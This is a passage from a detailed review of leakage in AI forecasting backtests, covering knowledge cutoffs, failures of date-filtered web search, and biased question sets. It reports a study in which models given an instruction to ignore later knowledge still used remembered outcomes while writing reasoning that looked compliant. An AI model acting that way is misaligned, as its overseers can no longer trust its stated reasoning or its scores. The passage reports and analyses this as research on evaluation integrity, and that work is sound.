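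An error in a model's stated cutoff causes leakage only if the model has knowledge of events after that date. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the worrying case, because it seems to have some knowledge of events up to about seven months after its stated cutoff. Grok 3's knowledge also ran past its stated cutoff, but only by a few weeks, which could be imprecision in the method. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b seems to have little knowledge of the ten months before its stated cutoff, so a researcher who trusts that date only loses some usable questions.

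The benchmark is better at showing where a model's solid knowledge ends than at showing that the model knows nothing about later events. Its prompt includes an instruction to write "I don't know" when unsure, and GPT-4o did so, or otherwise declined to answer, on 99% of the questions after its measured drop in October 2023. That agrees with OpenAI's date, but the results would be the same if the model had learned to refuse questions about later events that it partly knew.

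A model's knowledge can also end at different times for different sources. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They defined a model's *effective cutoff* for Wikipedia as the month whose versions it predicted best. The RedPajama models were trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but they predicted the 2019 versions best. Cheng and colleagues traced this to the many old pages in new web crawls and to deduplication software that misses copies with slight differences. As a result, older versions of an article can outnumber the latest one in the training data.

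An early effective cutoff doesn't make later questions safe from leakage, since the RedPajama models were also trained on the 2023 text. The same paper reports that the makers of one Falcon model excluded Wikipedia's own site from its training data, but the data still contained Wikipedia text copied on other sites. Excluding one source of an answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the answer stays out of the training data.

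Models can also gain information after pretraining. Paleka and colleagues point out that a stated cutoff may cover only the pretraining data, while the user feedback that developers collect for later training stages is newer and may reveal a little about events after the cutoff. These stages are no longer minor, and Anthropic describes the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as "substantial". System prompts can add facts too. The one for Anthropic's chat app reportedly told a model with a November 2024 cutoff that Donald Trump had been inaugurated on 20 January 2025. Researchers can avoid this by querying the model directly instead of through the app.

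Published cutoff dates for the same model can differ. The cutoff given earlier for Claude Haiku 4.5 was February 2025, but Anthropic's help page lists training data up to July 2025. A backtest should use the later date, because a question from April 2025 would pass the earlier cutoff even though the training data could contain its answer.

Paleka and colleagues propose two remedies. The safer one is to replace the cutoff with the model's release date, because most developers don't change a model after releasing it, so it can't have learned anything later. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) follow this rule in *Fake Date Tests* because they consider the term "cutoff" too vague. But the rule shortens the horizons that can be tested. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, so its longest horizon falls from ten months to just under six. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the longest horizon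 falls from seven months to two or three. There are no clean questions on release day, when people most want a score.

The less demanding remedy is to leave a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff. With a three-month buffer, Fable 5's longest horizon would be about seven months. That buffer would be long enough for the GPT-4o and Grok 3 cases but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo's. As cutoffs move closer to release dates, the two remedies converge.

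### Telling a model to forget

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can set aside its later knowledge when given an instruction such as "use only what you knew before 2023". If it could, none of these limits would matter, and researchers could choose from decades of old questions.

Li and colleagues gave nine models 477 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus (the paper says 470 in one place). Of these, 201 had resolved before the earliest model cutoff, April 2024, so every model could have learned the answers. The other 276 were supposed to have resolved after the latest cutoff, January 2025, so that no model could know the answers. Each question came with four prompts, which varied whether the model reasoned step by step before answering and whether it was told to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. They ran each combination three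 times and averaged the forecasts.

Their measure is the difference between the two groups:

gap = mean Brier score on later questions − mean Brier score on earlier questions

If the instruction worked fully and the two groups were equally hard, the gap would be zero. The instruction closed 48% of it. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suspect that heavily reported events such as elections are harder to suppress. This is a problem for forecasting tests, which contain many questions about such events.

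Models sometimes violated the instruction openly. Asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments' ratification of the accession, which could not have been known on 1 January of that year. But about 98% of the reasoning written under the instruction contained no reference to later events, and the gap remained. Finding nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning therefore does not rule out leakage.

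The three models with special training in reasoning had larger gaps than the other six:

| Prompt, with the instruction to ignore later knowledge | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.086 | 0.064 |
| Reason step by step first | 0.097 | 0.067 |

Li and colleagues think that this training teaches models to write reasoning that looks compliant but still leads to the answer they remember. They may be right, but it could also simply be that a model that remembers more has more to suppress, and so can have a larger gap even if it follows the instruction as well as the others do. Three models are too few to decide between these explanations. The second row also shows that asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the gap once the instruction was in place.

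All of this depends on the two groups being equally hard. If the later questions were simply more difficult, models would do worse on them without any leakage. To test this, Li and colleagues looked at questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before the stated cutoff of DeepSeek-V3.2 but after that of GPT-5.1:

| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from late 2024 | 0.136 | 0.204 |
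| Questions after both cutoffs | 0.23 | 0.21 |

This design controls well for overall difficulty because both models answered the same questions. DeepSeek did slightly worse on questions whose outcomes neither model could know, so general skill is unlikely to explain its lead on the late-2024 questions.

Li and colleagues also give neither the number of questions in this check nor a margin of error, and one quarter's questions may be few. The models come from different developers and may be good at different topics, although the paper says that the only variable is whether the questions fall before or after each model's cutoff. DeepSeek also had a few more months of news, which could improve its forecasts even where it had not seen the outcome. Using that news would still disobey the instruction, but it is different from remembering the answer.

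The models' cutoff dates are also uncertain. Li and colleagues list DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as December 2024 in one table and January 2025 in another. Pęzik and colleagues found no official cutoff for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.1, and measured a drop in knowledge as early as July 2024. If the same is true of V3.2, most of its solid knowledge ended before any of the late-2024 questions resolved. However, Li and colleagues found that V3.2's Brier scores jumped by about 0.17 in January 2025, while GPT-5.1's jumped by about 0.13 at its own cutoff in September 2024. Question difficulty alone is unlikely to explain why the two models' scores jumped at different times.

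The question grouping has a similar problem. One example of an outcome that no model could know is whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025. The question resolved Yes, so the ceasefire came before Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated cutoff in January.

Li and colleagues also used a human baseline. Metaculus forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, counting only forecasts from each question's first two weeks. This difference of 0.011 is much smaller than the models' gaps. The paper compares it with a gap of 0.13, which is about twice the figures in the table above and seems to be the gap without the instruction. Even a gap of 0.064 is nearly six times the human difference. However, the human scores are close to 0.25, the score of a constant 50% forecast, so they may not be a sensitive measure of difficulty.

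There is good evidence that the instruction fails, but weaker evidence of how badly. The 52% figure is specific to these models, questions and prompts, so nobody should use it to correct the score of another backtest.

### Changing only the date

Eliseev and Seleznev, two economists at the Bank of Russia, test the same kind of instruction by giving a model the same economic figures twice and changing only the date. This avoids comparing easy questions with hard ones.

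In one pair of prompts, the model must use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except the figures provided, which are a US interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. In the first prompt, the date is 15 May 2005, when these were the true figures, and the model must forecast the interest rate a year later. In the second, the date is 15 February 2030 and the model must forecast the rate in February 2031. A model that followed the instruction to ignore later knowledge would have no reason to treat the two cases differently.

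The test covered 80 dates between 2005 and 2025 and used forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth from three models, Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers collected 100 answers to each prompt, then shuffled the answers from the true and fake dates together thousands of times to see how often chance alone would produce two groups as different as the original two. Every model failed the test on all three variables, even after a correction for the number of dates (p at most 0.008).

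In November 2008, for example, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. Given these figures with the true date, the models mostly interpreted them as the start of a recession and forecast low growth and low inflation. With the date set to 2030, they gave more weight to inflation and forecast higher values for everything. DeepSeek's explanations often mentioned no actual event of the period, and its forecast for the true date looked reasonable except when compared with its forecast for 2030.

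This doesn't prove that the models used the outcome. The instruction to ignore information also covered the three years before the forecast date, and a real forecaster in November 2008 would have known about the financial crisis. When Eliseev and Seleznev read a sample of the explanations, they found only a few direct references to events after the forecast date. In a second version of the test, the forbidden period begins on the forecast date. All three models failed that too. In one answer with a forecast date of August 2008, Qwen3 cited the sharp fall in oil prices of late 2008 and early 2009, which a forecaster could not have known about at the time. Most of the differences in this version could still come from legitimate background knowledge, which a model has for 2008 but not for 2030.

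A model might also fail the test because it treats 2030 as a special year. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by varying the fake date up to 2035 and found that most forecasts changed much less from one fake date to another than between the true date and a fake one. Some of Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season, but its true-date and fake-date forecasts still differed when the month was the same. Passing the test would not show that a model is free of leaked knowledge, since that knowledge could influence both forecasts equally.

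The two studies support each other because their weaknesses differ. Li and colleagues measure the effect on accuracy but must assume that two sets of questions are equally hard. Eliseev and Seleznev don't need that assumption but cannot say how much the failure improves a score. Neither study covers the models of late 2026, which may follow such instructions better. Until someone shows that they do, a backtest on events before the cutoff does not measure forecasting.

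### Auditing one model for leakage

It can be unclear whether a model knows the outcomes of questions close to its cutoff. FutureSearch faced this problem with BTF-3, a backtest of 2,386 questions that gives models a stored copy of the web. The forecast dates are in late April and May 2026, and the questions resolve over the following months. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026, so the strict rule would have excluded many of the questions for it. It had the best score of any single model, 0.120, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 0.132. FutureSearch ran four checks before publishing the result.

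The *recall probes* tested the model's memory directly. FutureSearch asked it to pick the outcomes of five hard-to-guess events from May 2026, including the Kentucky Derby, Eurovision and the first round of Colombia's election. It had to choose an answer, so refusals couldn't mask its recall, as they may have with GPT-4o. It got none right and also missed the winner of the Masters golf tournament in April. FutureSearch concluded that the model's usable memory fades around March.

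Missing all five questions can rule out broad knowledge of such events, but the model may still remember some of them. A model that remembered half of them would miss all five only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), while one that remembered a fifth would miss all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

For the *timing gradients*, FutureSearch examined how the model's lead over the others varied with resolution date and forecast date. If the model had learned outcomes in training, its lead should be largest on questions that resolved soon after the end of its training data. But the lead was smaller on questions that resolved within days of late May than on those that resolved six weeks later. It was also flat or slightly larger for later forecast dates, although these span only a few weeks, so a trend would be hard to see. This is the most convincing of the four checks, because it uses the scores on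 the whole benchmark and would detect remembered outcomes even if the model never revealed them.

The *confidence audit* looked for forecasts so certain that the model might have remembered the outcome. Opus 5 gave fewer forecasts of at least 98% certainty than most of the other models, and it was never nearly certain and right on a question where all the others disagreed. The audit would expose a model that remembers an outcome clearly, but it could miss a vague memory that moves a forecast from 60% to 75%.

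In the *trace audit*, FutureSearch read the model's work on the questions where it beat the others by the most. Every source its argument depended on dated from before the forecast date, and the other models could all have found it too. Most of these wins were correct No forecasts on whether something would happen by a deadline, which suggests sound scepticism more than foreknowledge. A sample of the model's search queries contained no terms that became relevant only later. A clean trace is weak evidence by itself, since the reasoning also looked clean in Li and colleagues' experiment. The queries are somewhat better evidence, because they show what the model was looking for before it had to justify an answer.

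Opus 5 was trained on more news from spring 2026 than its rivals. FutureSearch could not rule out that this helped it search for the right things, even if it had memorized no outcomes. The same advantage could also affect the rest of the leaderboard, where cutoffs range from June 2025 to May 2026. The four best single models all have cutoffs in 2026, and the two GLM models at the bottom have cutoffs in mid-2025. But newer models also tend to be more capable, so the ranking cannot separate the effect of a later cutoff from that of greater capability.

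Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 both have a training cutoff of January 2026, but their scores on the leaderboard differ by 0.010. Opus 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 0.011 on the questions that both answered. A difference of about that size can therefore arise without fresher training data, although this doesn't show that Opus 5's lead did.

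## Backtests with date-filtered web search

A model that has not learned an outcome in training can still find it on the web if the backtest gives it a search tool. To prevent this, most backtests with search have relied on the date filters of ordinary search engines.

### From question to forecast

Metaculus opened the question "Will an additional state join NATO before 2024?" on 18 November 2021, and it resolved Yes on 4 April 2023, when Finland joined. To use it in a backtest, a researcher takes the opening date as t0 and asks a language model to write search queries about the question. Software sends each query to a search engine with a date limit, such as "before:2021-11-18" on Google, and downloads the pages. The forecasting model then reads the pages, or a summary of them, and gives a probability.

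In early systems, the model wrote all its queries before it saw any results. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues at the hedge fund Bridgewater, 2025) compared this with an agent that reads some results and then searches again. On ForecastBench questions, the Brier score was 0.123 without search, 0.117 with fixed queries and 0.114 with the agent. Follow-up queries help, but each one also increases the chance that the agent finds a page containing the answer.

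The date filter is the weak point of these backtests. A search engine compares the cutoff date with the date it has recorded for a page, then returns the current version of the page. The recorded date may be wrong, and the text may have changed since then.

### Two claims from 2024

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues built an early system of this kind and tested it on questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, relying on dates to keep later articles out. *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* (2024), by Phan, Khoja and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, also used dated retrieval, and added a filter that discarded articles with obviously later information.

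Critics replied quickly. Halawi raised problems with the knowledge cutoff of GPT-4o, the model behind the superhuman claim. Paleka and colleagues later found that GPT-4o's output mentioned a Biden–Xi meeting that took place after its stated cutoff. Four people from FutureSearch wrote a rebuttal, *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*. Paleka and colleagues then used both 2024 systems as examples in their wider critique. They admitted that they had no proof that the flaws had raised either system's score, but argued that the tests could not rule it out. This is enough to reject the tests as evidence, but it does not show that the systems forecast badly.

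In ForecastBench's first live round, in July 2024, the best model did clearly worse than the superforecasters, which makes the superhuman claim hard to believe. The comparison is indirect because the models in that round had simpler tools than a purpose-built system.

A more careful backtest followed in November 2025. On 498 ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters scored 0.1110, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.15). They called their work the first to "verifiably" reach expert level at scale, which implies they did not accept the earlier claims. The best evidence for parity with superforecasters is now the live result of July 2026. There is still no good evidence that any system was superhuman in 2024.

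### An audit of the date filter

Until 2026, the evidence against date filters consisted of a few examples. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often the filters fail. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments and set t0 to each question's opening date. A language model wrote 10 to 20 queries per question, and Google searches with the "before" filter returned about 100 pages per question, 38,879 in all. They repeated this with DuckDuckGo's date-range filter and got usable results for 389 of the questions, with 34,454 pages in all.

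A second language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, then judged every page. It received the question, the correct answer, t0 and the page's text, and scored the most revealing piece of later information from 0 to 4. The prompt illustrated the scale with an invented question from January 2021, whether countries X and Y would both ratify a treaty by 2024:

| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing later, or nothing relevant | "Copyright 2024" |
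| 1 | On the topic, but no help | In 2024 the treaty's secretariat renamed a working group |
| 2 | Weak hint | In 2023 X joined a related initiative |
| 3 | Major evidence, or the answer to one part | In 2023 X's parliament introduced a ratification bill |
| 4 | The answer | The official registry shows that X ratified in 2023 and that Y is not eligible |

Nearly every question had at least one page with later information on its topic, and many had far worse:

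| Share of questions with at least one page at this level | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic (1 or more) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Weak hint (2 or more) | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| Major leakage (3 or more) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Direct answer (4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

To check the judge, two people scored 134 pages on the same scale. When 0 and 1 were counted as the same score, the judge agreed with them on 76.1% of the pages, and most disagreements were by one step. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.85. Of the 23 pages the judge scored 4, the people had scored 18 as 4 and five as 3.

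That is good agreement page by page, but the percentages per question are less certain than it suggests. With about 100 pages per question, a single false alarm is enough to count the question as leaking. Among the 68 pages that people scored 0 or 1, the judge gave one a 3. If it made that mistake at the same rate everywhere, and independently from page to page, then

1 − (67/68)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.77

so 77% of questions would show "major leakage" by error alone. One mistake is far too few to estimate a rate from, and the errors probably cluster on certain questions. Still, the true figure could be well below 71%.

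The figure for direct answers has the same weakness. None of the 87 pages that people scored 2 or lower got a 4 from the judge, but an error rate of one in 200 would probably not show up in a sample that small, and it would be enough to flag 39% of questions by mistake. The judge must also have missed some leaks, because it read only selected passages of long pages. The filters clearly fail, since the individual cases are easy to confirm, but the exact percentages are rough.

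Leakage was more common for older questions. This table gives the share of pages, not questions, with any later information:

| Year of t0 | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| 2022 | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| 2023 | 34.5% | 31.4% |
| 2025 | 26.6% | 27.7% |

The set contained no questions from 2024. El Lahib and colleagues give the natural explanation that older pages have had more time to pick up updates. These rates include harmless items such as copyright lines, so they overstate the leakage that would help a forecaster. But recent questions are not safe either, because more than a quarter of the pages for 2025 contained something from after t0.

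### How later information reaches an old page

El Lahib and colleagues describe four mechanisms. The simplest is that publishers update their pages. For a question from November 2021 on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a database of North Korean missile launches. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, published the database in 2017 and added launches to it through 2023.

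For the same question, the search also returned a 2016 article on nuclear deterrence. The article contained nothing later than t0, but a snippet in the box of related articles next to it reported a launch in December 2023. Checking the article's date or main text would not have caught this.

A page can also reveal an answer by omission. One question from October 2021 was whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024. The filter let through a CNN timeline of the conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025, which shows no war in the relevant years. A model can infer No from that without reading any statement of the outcome. The filter also missed the date in the page's URL, which contains "2025/06". The judge could give such pages at most a 3, because an omission can be accidental.

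Pages can also carry wrong dates. For the NATO question, one result was labeled as last updated in 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. Researchers who try to fix the search engine's filter by checking the date on each page would also let this one through.

Live data on a web page can get later information past a date filter, just as page updates can. Alur and colleagues asked a search provider about shares in Tapestry, a fashion company, with a date limit of 21 July 2024. The reply included the share price on 23 July 2025, from a live widget on a financial website. Under the same limit, a query about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi returned the current version of a Wikipedia page, which included his December 2024 rating milestone and a 2025 tournament result. Share prices and chess ratings are standard subjects of ForecastBench's dataset questions, so backtests on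 those questions often run into this problem.

### How much leaked pages improve a score

El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts by having gpt-oss-120b answer the same questions with different groups of pages from the Google search. The 93 yes-or-no questions were from 2025, after the model's training cutoff, and each had at least one page that gave the answer.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
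|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Clean pages only (no later information) | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

When given leak-free pages, the model did little better than someone who always says 50%, but its score improved to 0.108 when the pages leaked strongly. On many question sets, that score would look like expert forecasting. The result also supports the judge's labels, because pages wrongly marked as revealing would not have helped this much. This support is limited because the same model judged the pages and made the forecasts, and it may misread a page the same way each time.

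The model did worse with only the answer pages than with the score-3 pages added. Half of its forecasts were within 12 percentage points of the outcome (√0.014 ≈ 0.12), so the mean of 0.129 must come from a minority of large errors. El Lahib and colleagues think the additional pages corroborate the answer and keep the model from overreacting to a misleading snippet. The prompt may also have contributed, because it told the model that the resolution criteria "have not yet been satisfied" and to put extra weight on the status quo, which is a reason to distrust a page that reports the event.

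The drop of 0.134 is probably larger than the inflation in an ordinary backtest, because the researchers picked questions for which an answer had leaked. They also showed the model only the leaking pages, while an ordinary pipeline would mix two or three such pages with dozens of others, and the model might overlook them. The clean pages may also be an unfairly weak baseline. The model forecast no better with them than with no pages, although good search normally helps. Publishers probably update the most relevant pages most often, so removing every page with later information would leave mainly background material.

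If the full drop of 0.134 occurs on the 41% of questions with a direct answer on Google and the others are unaffected, the average inflation is roughly 0.41 × 0.134, or 0.055. Leaks on the other questions would raise this figure, and overlooked pages would lower it.

A separate measurement gave a similar result. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of engineering tasks in which agents search stored copies of web pages. To test the stored copies for leaks, the researchers had a model forecast 150 resolved Polymarket questions. The model matched the market price when it used the stored pages, but beat it by 0.052 when search results were only filtered by publication date. This figure is close to 0.055 partly by luck, since the models, questions and search engines all differ. But the second test found a large effect even though it did not select questions for having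 leaked. For comparison, superforecasters led the best model in ForecastBench's first round by 0.026.

Alur and colleagues found far less leakage in their own system, which ran on OpenAI's o3. They estimated that 1.65% of its search results contained later information. When they removed every result that a judge model had flagged, the Brier score hardly changed, from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Even when they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with five or more flagged results, the score was 0.1166.

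The same report contains a counterexample. On a harder set of prediction-market questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.1076, better than every other model Alur and colleagues tested and better than the market price, at 0.1106. They then found that 17% of its news queries had leaked, affecting 57% of the benchmark, and dismissed the score as a "mirage". They concluded that this model exploits leaks more effectively than the others. Part of the difference may come from the questions, but a low leakage rate for one model in a backtest does not guarantee a low rate for another. El Lahib and colleagues also used gpt-oss-120b, which is one more reason to treat 0.134 as a high estimate.

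A page doesn't need to state the answer to distort a score. Zhang and Stadie modelled a leak as something that pulls an honest forecast part of the way towards the outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w runs from 0 for no leak to 1 for the full answer. The leak multiplies the forecast's error by 1 − w, and the Brier score squares that error, so the leak removes a share w(2 − w) of the leak-free score. Suppose the leak-free forecast is 40% and the event happens, for a score of 0.36. A hint that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, lowers the score by 0.27 to 0.09, and this drop is three quarters of what the full answer would produce. Zhang and Stadie considered memory leakage, but the same arithmetic applies to a hint on a web page. A researcher who blocks only the pages with direct answers may therefore leave much of the inflation in measured accuracy.

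### Old pages in an order shaped by later events

Ranking leakage would remain even if every page were unchanged since t0. When a user searches for pages from 2022, Google ranks them with today's algorithm. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, suggested in 2024 that this could favour pages that became important later, and Paleka and colleagues collected examples.

A search for "jan 6", limited to results from before 2020, returned a misdated page first and an article on how the Electoral College works second. That article is a strange match for a calendar date unless the search engine associates the date with the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The "wuhan" search described earlier follows the same pattern.

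A search for "October 7", limited to results from before 2022, returned several articles on conflict in the Middle East. For comparison, a search for "June 18" with the same limit returned ordinary results about the date, with no mention of the Battle of Waterloo, fought on that day in 1815. So the search engine does not return military history for every date. A search for "Yamal", limited to the first half of 2022, returned a Barcelona fan forum thread about the 14-year-old Lamine Yamal among the top five results. Although the thread is old, its high ranking would give a useful hint to a model forecasting which young footballers would become stars.

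These examples are suggestive, but Paleka and colleagues chose search terms that they knew had become famous, and they had no record of what Google would have returned at the time. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System*, ran a controlled experiment on a different kind of search, for tables and text passages that together answer a request. They kept the documents, the index and the ranking rule fixed, and varied only whether the system could learn from later queries as well as earlier ones. Access to later queries raised the share of relevant items in the top 100 results by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points, a statistically significant gain in all 12 settings. The experiment used a simple simulated memory of past searches, so the size of the effect may not apply to Google, but it shows that a search system can benefit from hindsight even when every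 document it returns is old.

Cole and colleagues tested whether date-filtered web search favours items that became prominent after the cutoff date. Their agents use a backtesting service from Exa, a search company, that returns stored versions of pages from a chosen date. Only three of 300 search sessions for research papers returned something that was too new or impossible to date, as did one of 300 sessions for code libraries. The researchers then ran a matched-pair test, which compared similar papers and software packages of which only some became prominent after the cutoff. The search slightly favoured those that did, by about as much as ordinary live search does, so returning stored pages removes later text but does not restore the old ranking.

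The measured preference is slight, and forecasts based on this service were no better than the market price. Ranking leakage is therefore probably a much smaller problem than leaked text, although 150 questions are too few to rule out a modest gain.

Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by word counts, giving a page more weight the more often it uses the rarer words in the query. This method uses no information about later events. Another option is to match queries to pages with a language model from before t0. They warn that either method could make the search results much worse, and a backtest with poor search underestimates how well a forecaster would have done with a good search engine at the time.

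### Removing suspect pages with a language model

Many researchers now add a second check after the date filter, and FABench also screens its pages. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four layers of protection. A date filter on the search engine Brave removes most pages from after the forecast date. A language model reads the remaining results and discards those that leak later information. Data tools return only observations from before the forecast date, and the software blocks pages that would show the resolution, such as the question's own page on the market Manifold. The date filter is still useful because without it the language model would have to discard most of the search results.

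Data tools can leak later information even when their results are limited by date. A tool that dates figures by the period they describe would give a model forecasting as of 1 July the UK growth figure for the second quarter, which came out six weeks later. Revised data cause a similar problem. Paleka and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer report the original values, the only ones a forecaster could have seen at the time.

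A language model is good at catching explicit statements about later events, but it misses a fair number of leaks. Alur and colleagues checked 502 of their judge's decisions by hand:

| | Judge flagged it | Judge passed it |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | 16 | 9 |
| No leak | 65 | 412 |

The paper describes the judge as having high recall, meaning it catches most leaks, but the judge missed 9 of the 25 leaks. The results it passed were clean 98% of the time, mainly because leaks were rare.

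Their estimate that 1.65% of results leaked is probably too low as well. It assumes that the judge catches 64% of leaks overall, as it did in this sample. But flagged results made up 16% of the sample and only 5% of all results, so the sample overrepresents leaks that the judge caught. A better method is to apply the error rate among passed results (9 of 421) to all 4,175 of them, which gives about 89 missed leaks instead of 26 and a total leakage rate of about 3%. This is still low, but it makes removing flagged results less reassuring, since most of the leaks would have stayed in.

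Another approach checks the forecast instead of the pages. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) breaks the model's explanation into single claims and checks when each one became public. If a claim is too recent, the model must rewrite the forecast using only the claims that passed. This catches later facts from memory or search if the model writes them down. It would probably have missed most of the leakage in Li and colleagues' experiment, because the models rarely mentioned later events in their reasoning.

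Paleka and colleagues point out that removing pages also introduces a bias. For example, an article from June might explain why a candidate was likely to lose, and the publisher might add a paragraph when she won in November. A forecaster in June would have read the original article and perhaps been misled by it. In the backtest, the judge discards the whole page because of the new paragraph, so the model is not exposed to the misleading argument and its forecast looks better than it would have been in June. In other cases, the discarded page contained good evidence and the model looks worse, so the overall direction of the bias is unclear. A better judge would not remove the bias, because rejecting the updated page is correct, and the backtest needs the article as it read in June.

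## Question sets that give the answer away

A model can work out an answer from the fact that a question is in the test, even if it has no memory of the outcome and reads only pages that don't reveal it. Paleka and colleagues imagine that someone asked in 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She died in 2022, so a researcher building a backtest in 2025 can include the question with the answer No. Nobody could have confirmed a Yes until 2026, when she would have turned 100, so a model that knows the year is 2025 can infer from the question's inclusion that the answer is No.

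### Why every answer must be checkable

Bayes' rule shows what a question's presence in the set reveals:

P(Yes | in set) = P(in set | Yes) × P(Yes) / [P(in set | Yes) × P(Yes) + P(in set | No) × P(No)]

If a question is equally likely to enter the set whichever way it turns out, the right-hand side reduces to P(Yes), and the question's presence reveals nothing about its answer. Collecting "all questions that have resolved" makes those chances unequal. In 2025, the question about the Queen could enter the set with a No but not with a Yes, so the formula gives Yes a probability of zero. Questions about whether something will happen by a deadline are biased towards Yes, because early Yes answers are overrepresented, as they are in live tests. Unlike a live test, a backtest does not eventually get the missing No answers.

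Paleka and colleagues therefore propose that a backtest include a question only if every possible resolution can be checked by the test date. For a question with a deadline, the earlier condition on dates becomes

c ≤ t0 < deadline ≤ T

where the deadline has replaced the resolution. The question about the Queen has met the last part of this condition since April 2026.

Paleka and colleagues found questions in existing sets that give the answer away. Halawi and colleagues' 2024 backtest asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Since that deadline was still years away, the only way the question could have resolved by the time of the test was as Yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in the set had resolved early in this way, as had at least 10% in an older version of *PROPHET* (Tao, Bai and colleagues, 2025). The current version uses Polymarket questions that resolved in January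 2025.

If a share s of the questions settled early and an honest forecaster would average a Brier score of b on them, a model that deduces all their answers improves its overall score by s × b. With s at 10% and b at 0.25, the improvement is 0.025, almost as large as the superforecasters' lead over the best model in ForecastBench's first round. With s at 3.8% and the same b, it is about 0.01. These are upper limits for those values, because a model can deduce the answers only if it realises that it is in a backtest and guesses roughly when the test takes place.

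Newer question sets can also break the rule. Wang and colleagues included only Polymarket questions that had resolved by 16 September 2026. One example is "Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?", which could have resolved before its deadline only if the answer was Yes. They also tested a model called GPT-6 Astra, whose name might have given away the answer.

Tao and colleagues' current version depends on the outcomes in another way. They score each news article by how much the event it reports raises the probability of the answer that turned out to be true, and use these scores to filter the questions. This reasonably removes questions that no article helps with, since those mostly test luck, but it also removes questions where the news pointed firmly the wrong way. The news is rarely misleading in the questions that remain, so a model that relies too heavily on the news will do well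 on them. Hindcast's selection of markets has a similar weakness.

### What the rule costs

The checkable-resolution rule removes questions with distant deadlines, and backtests already have too few of those. The pool of usable questions is also much smaller than the number collected. Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024), in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, examined the 50,343 questions that Halawi and colleagues had collected from five forecasting platforms. Only 21,149 had resolved, and 5,516 yes-or-no questions passed Halawi and colleagues' quality filter. Many of the others were personal or, like "Will Jamaica beat Mexico?", had no time frame.

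One common filter drops questions that attracted few forecasters. On Manifold, more than half of the questions that resolved in each month of late 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters. Some were questions like "Will I lift weights today?", but Paleka and colleagues found that the filter also discards many reasonable questions, particularly ones that resolve quickly. Questions that resolve quickly are also the most likely to pass the checkable-resolution rule, so using both filters greatly shrinks the question set.

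### Questions written from later news

Researchers can get around the shortage by having a language model write questions from news articles. Dai and colleagues built Daily Oracle this way. It had 31,510 questions covering 2020 to 2024 when they analysed it, and it grows every day. A program picks six articles a day, and a model writes two yes-or-no questions and two multiple-choice questions from each suitable article. The answer must be Yes to the first yes-or-no question and No to the second. The model also writes three wrong options for each multiple-choice question. Another model then gives each question up to two points on each of seven criteria, such as whether the wording leaks the answer. Questions need at least 13 of the 14 points to be kept, so a question can lose a point for leakage and still be included.

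Every question starts from a news report, which favours events that happened, and the effect can be large. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening and is 20 times as likely to produce a question if it does happen. Then

P(Yes | in set) = (20 × 0.05) / (20 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

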